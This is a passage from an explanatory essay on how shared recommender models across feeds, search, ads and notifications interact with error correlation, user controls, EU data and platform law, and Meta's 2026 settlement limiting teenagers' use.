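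Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. In predicting whether celebrities in photos wore earrings or a necklace, models trained from scratch had more errors in common than models built on CLIP, a shared image model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photos.

Among models that shared a pretrained base, those that kept it frozen made more errors in common than those that fine-tuned all of it, for both images and text. In the text experiments, though, models that kept 99.92% of the original weights had about as many errors in common as fully fine-tuned ones, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of shared errors.

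None of these experiments involved a recommender. By analogy, two rankers that read the same stored user embedding might share more errors than two that use separately fine-tuned copies of the same backbone, even though the first two share no ranking weights. Real rankers also use many other inputs, which could offset errors in the embedding or contain the same ones.

Pinterest's PinFM backbone was bad at judging new Pins, which Pinterest corrected for on the Home Feed but not on Related Pins. A weakness in a shared backbone can therefore affect several surfaces to different degrees, because each surface's ranker can compensate for it. The published tests don't show whether the same users were badly served on both surfaces.

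A platform could find out by asking a sample of people about each surface and calculating H. H could exceed 1 even with separate rankers, since newcomers with short histories are hard for any ranker to serve. To tell whether the shared model is responsible, the platform would have to compare H between users with a shared ranker and users with separate ones.

### One fix for every surface

Suppose a platform develops a signal that identifies videos promoting dangerous diets. If the feed, search and notifications have separate rankers, each team has to add the signal and test it, whereas engineers can add it to a shared ranker once. Separate rankers can get much of this benefit by using a shared signal, such as the labels that a language model gives Instagram posts. But if that model mislabels videos about recovering from an eating disorder as diet promotion, those videos could also lose viewers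 on every surface at once.

Changing a shared model's weights is a less selective fix. At Pinterest, for example, a change to the merged ads model helped Related Pins but not Search. Such a change can be limited to one surface only if the model has a part that serves only that surface.

User controls could also benefit from a shared model. Meta told investors in July 2026 that people can tune their recommendations by writing requests in ordinary language on Instagram's "Your Algo" page, and that Facebook has a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Instagram had introduced an earlier version for Reels in December 2025. In July, Meta did not list the surfaces each tool affects, mention ads or notifications, or say that a request on one app carries over to the other.

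Early results for the Facebook tool showed over 80% retention among people who engaged with it, which could mean they kept using the tool or kept using Facebook. Neither would show that they got the changes they asked for. A more useful test would count, for example, how many diet videos someone sees on each surface before and after asking for fewer.

Whether a user's request for fewer diet videos applies on every surface depends on how the surfaces are connected. A language model that ranks from prompts could receive the request in every prompt, whichever surface the user opens. Separate rankers could all read the request from a database, but each team would have to build the connection. If surfaces share a user embedding, the person's old clicks on diet videos may still influence that embedding, so other surfaces could keep recommending such videos unless engineers also filter the history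 or the results.

### Pooled data under European law

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that many businesses depend on to reach customers. Their most important products are called "core platform services", which for Meta include Facebook, Instagram and its advertising system. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get a user's consent before combining personal data from one core service with data from its other services, or using that data in another that it provides separately. People who refuse must get a less personalized but equivalent alternative.

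In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking this rule. From March to November 2024, people in the EU who used Facebook or Instagram had to choose between letting Meta combine their data for personalized ads and paying for a version without ads. The Commission decided that Meta should also have offered an equivalent service that used less personal data.

Meta had meanwhile added a free option with "less personalized ads", which it chooses mainly from what someone sees in the current session, plus a few facts such as age, gender and location. In December 2025 the Commission said Meta had agreed to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less for more limited personalization.

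Article 5(2) applies to combining data from different services. The feed and Reels are surfaces of one service, Instagram, so Meta can generally pool what people do on them without the consent it requires. Meta generally does need that consent to combine Instagram activity with Facebook activity, or to combine either with data from its advertising system. The article doesn't apply to Netflix or Pinterest because they are not gatekeepers.

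Suppose someone who has refused consent taps on a post about tents on Instagram. Software can leave that tap out of the history a model uses to choose an ad on Facebook. Training is a harder question, because if the tap helps train weights that also serve Facebook, Meta may be using Instagram data in another service even though nobody can find the tap in the weights. This matters for a model like GEM, which learns from all of Meta's ad surfaces. The safest approach would be to train the shared model only on data from people who have consented.

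European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that whether a trained model contains personal data has to be decided case by case. A user's stored embedding is easier to judge than a shared weight because it describes one identifiable person, and it is easier to delete if that person withdraws consent. Removing the effect of their behaviour on the shared weights could require retraining the model without their data. Netflix could do this when it retrains its foundation model from scratch each month, but a company that only updates old weights would have no such regular opportunity.

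The law therefore makes some pooled data harder to use but doesn't ban shared weights or a shared objective. Meta could train a Facebook ranker and an Instagram ranker separately and still judge both by how often people return. But to measure one person's total time across the two apps, it would have to link that person's accounts, which may itself require consent.

### One recommender system or several?

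The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. Article 38 also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

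The phrase "each of their recommender systems" was easier to apply when each surface had its own ranker. A company that uses one model to rank the feed, short videos and search results might argue that it has one system and needs only one alternative. But the act defines a recommender system by its function of suggesting or prioritizing information in the platform's interface. Article 27 also says that where users have several options, they must be able to switch in the part of the interface where the ranking happens. Both points favour treating the surfaces as separate systems, even if they share a model. This reasoning is harder to apply to push notifications, which appear outside the app.

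A shared model also makes the explanation of criteria less informative. A company could once list hand-built signals such as "how often you have liked this author". With a transformer that reads a thousand past actions, it may have little to list beyond "your activity". The value formula would tell users more about the platform's goals than a list of inputs, because it shows whether the platform gives more weight to a comment, a minute of viewing or a return visit. X has published such weights.

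The largest platforms must also assess certain risks, including risks to minors and to people's well-being, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. A new backbone could warrant a fresh assessment because it changes many surfaces at once. Assessing the surfaces together could also reveal effects that separate reviews would miss, such as a late-night notification that leads to an hour in the video section.

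Outsiders have two main ways to check such assessments. The act requires an independent audit every year and lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. The detailed rules for researchers took effect in October 2025. That month the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

### Limits for minors in the United States

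In July 2026, New York published detailed rules for a law it had passed in 2024. Starting in January 2027, the rules bar large social platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past likes or other engagement, and from sending them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Parents can consent to lift both limits, as WNYC's *New Yorkers will have to prove they're adults to scroll* explains. California passed a similar law in 2024, which technology companies have challenged in court.

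The feed rule limits what information a ranker may use, whether or not the ranker shares a backbone with other surfaces. A platform with one shared model could keep that model and give it an empty history for minors, or sort minors' feeds by date instead. The notification rule is even simpler because it limits when a platform may send notifications rather than how it chooses them.

Meta's agreement with state attorneys general goes further. The states had accused the company of building features that encouraged compulsive use by young people, and the two sides settled in August 2026, about a week into the trial. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). It will pay up to about $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according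 to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that Florida and New Mexico did not join.

The court approved the deal on 26 August, and its deadlines run from the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that most terms will last ten years. The summary from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives some details that Meta's leaves out, including the night-time notification hours. For users under 18, the main terms affect these parts of the apps:

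| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day, unless a parent agrees to more | Facebook and Instagram combined, except direct messages |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it | Feed, Stories, Explore, Reels and posting, but not direct messages |
| No notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Push notifications, with exceptions in school hours for direct messages and security alerts |
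| Option to choose a feed without personalized recommendations | "Feed", with no list of surfaces in either summary |

The time limit suits a shared model unusually well because it caps a teenager's total time across Meta's apps. If a better notification brings a teenager into Reels for 20 minutes, those minutes count, whichever ranker was responsible. Time on Facebook and Instagram counts toward the same limit, and Meta must also include time on any second account it detects. To calculate the total, Meta must link a person's activity across apps, and European law normally requires consent for this kind of combination. A European law that required such a limit could provide another legal basis for linking the activity.

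A cap doesn't change what the model optimizes for while use is below the limit. If a teenager spends 70 minutes a day on the apps, a ranker can still be optimized to raise that to 120. The agreement also requires a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and others when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes, but these only interrupt use. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Meta can keep using behavioural data to work out how to hold people's attention. It also criticizes the agreement for leaving teenagers to turn on the non-algorithmic feed instead of making it the default.

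Both objections seem right about the rankers, though the time limit and night block could reduce use a lot. If someone regularly reaches the two-hour limit, more addictive recommendations can't increase their time in the capped parts of the apps. Meta then has a reason to make that time more valuable, perhaps with better ads, or to encourage use of the messaging features that the limit doesn't cover.

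Meta argues that restricted teenagers will move to other apps. The field experiments on adults partly support this, since people who cut their use of Facebook or Instagram spent more than half of the freed time on other phone apps. To address this, the agreement makes about 30% of the money depend on whether TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's limit falls to one hour and its night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

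Legislators may not be able to copy these terms. According to Jackson, some critics think courts would have found some of the terms unconstitutional if a law or court order had imposed them. The agreement is possible because Meta consented to it, and other companies haven't agreed to the same terms.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

The agreement also gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. If surfaces share a model, reviewing only one of them would not be enough. Suppose a teenager chooses the non-personalized feed. The auditor could easily confirm that posts appear in chronological order. But what the teenager taps there might still update an embedding that Reels, ads and notifications use, so the choice could change the feed without changing the rest of the app.

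To check this, the auditor would need a record of which surfaces use which histories, embeddings and weights. Test accounts could then show whether a choice on one surface changes what appears on the others. The weights alone would reveal little about the model's purpose, because people set much of it in the value formulas and in their decisions about what to launch. The auditor would also need those formulas and the results of the A/B tests behind recent launches, including tests of versions that the company rejected. If Meta repeatedly rejected rankers because they reduced time in the app, even though teenagers rated them more highly, the auditor could see this in those records even if no model had ever been trained to maximize time.
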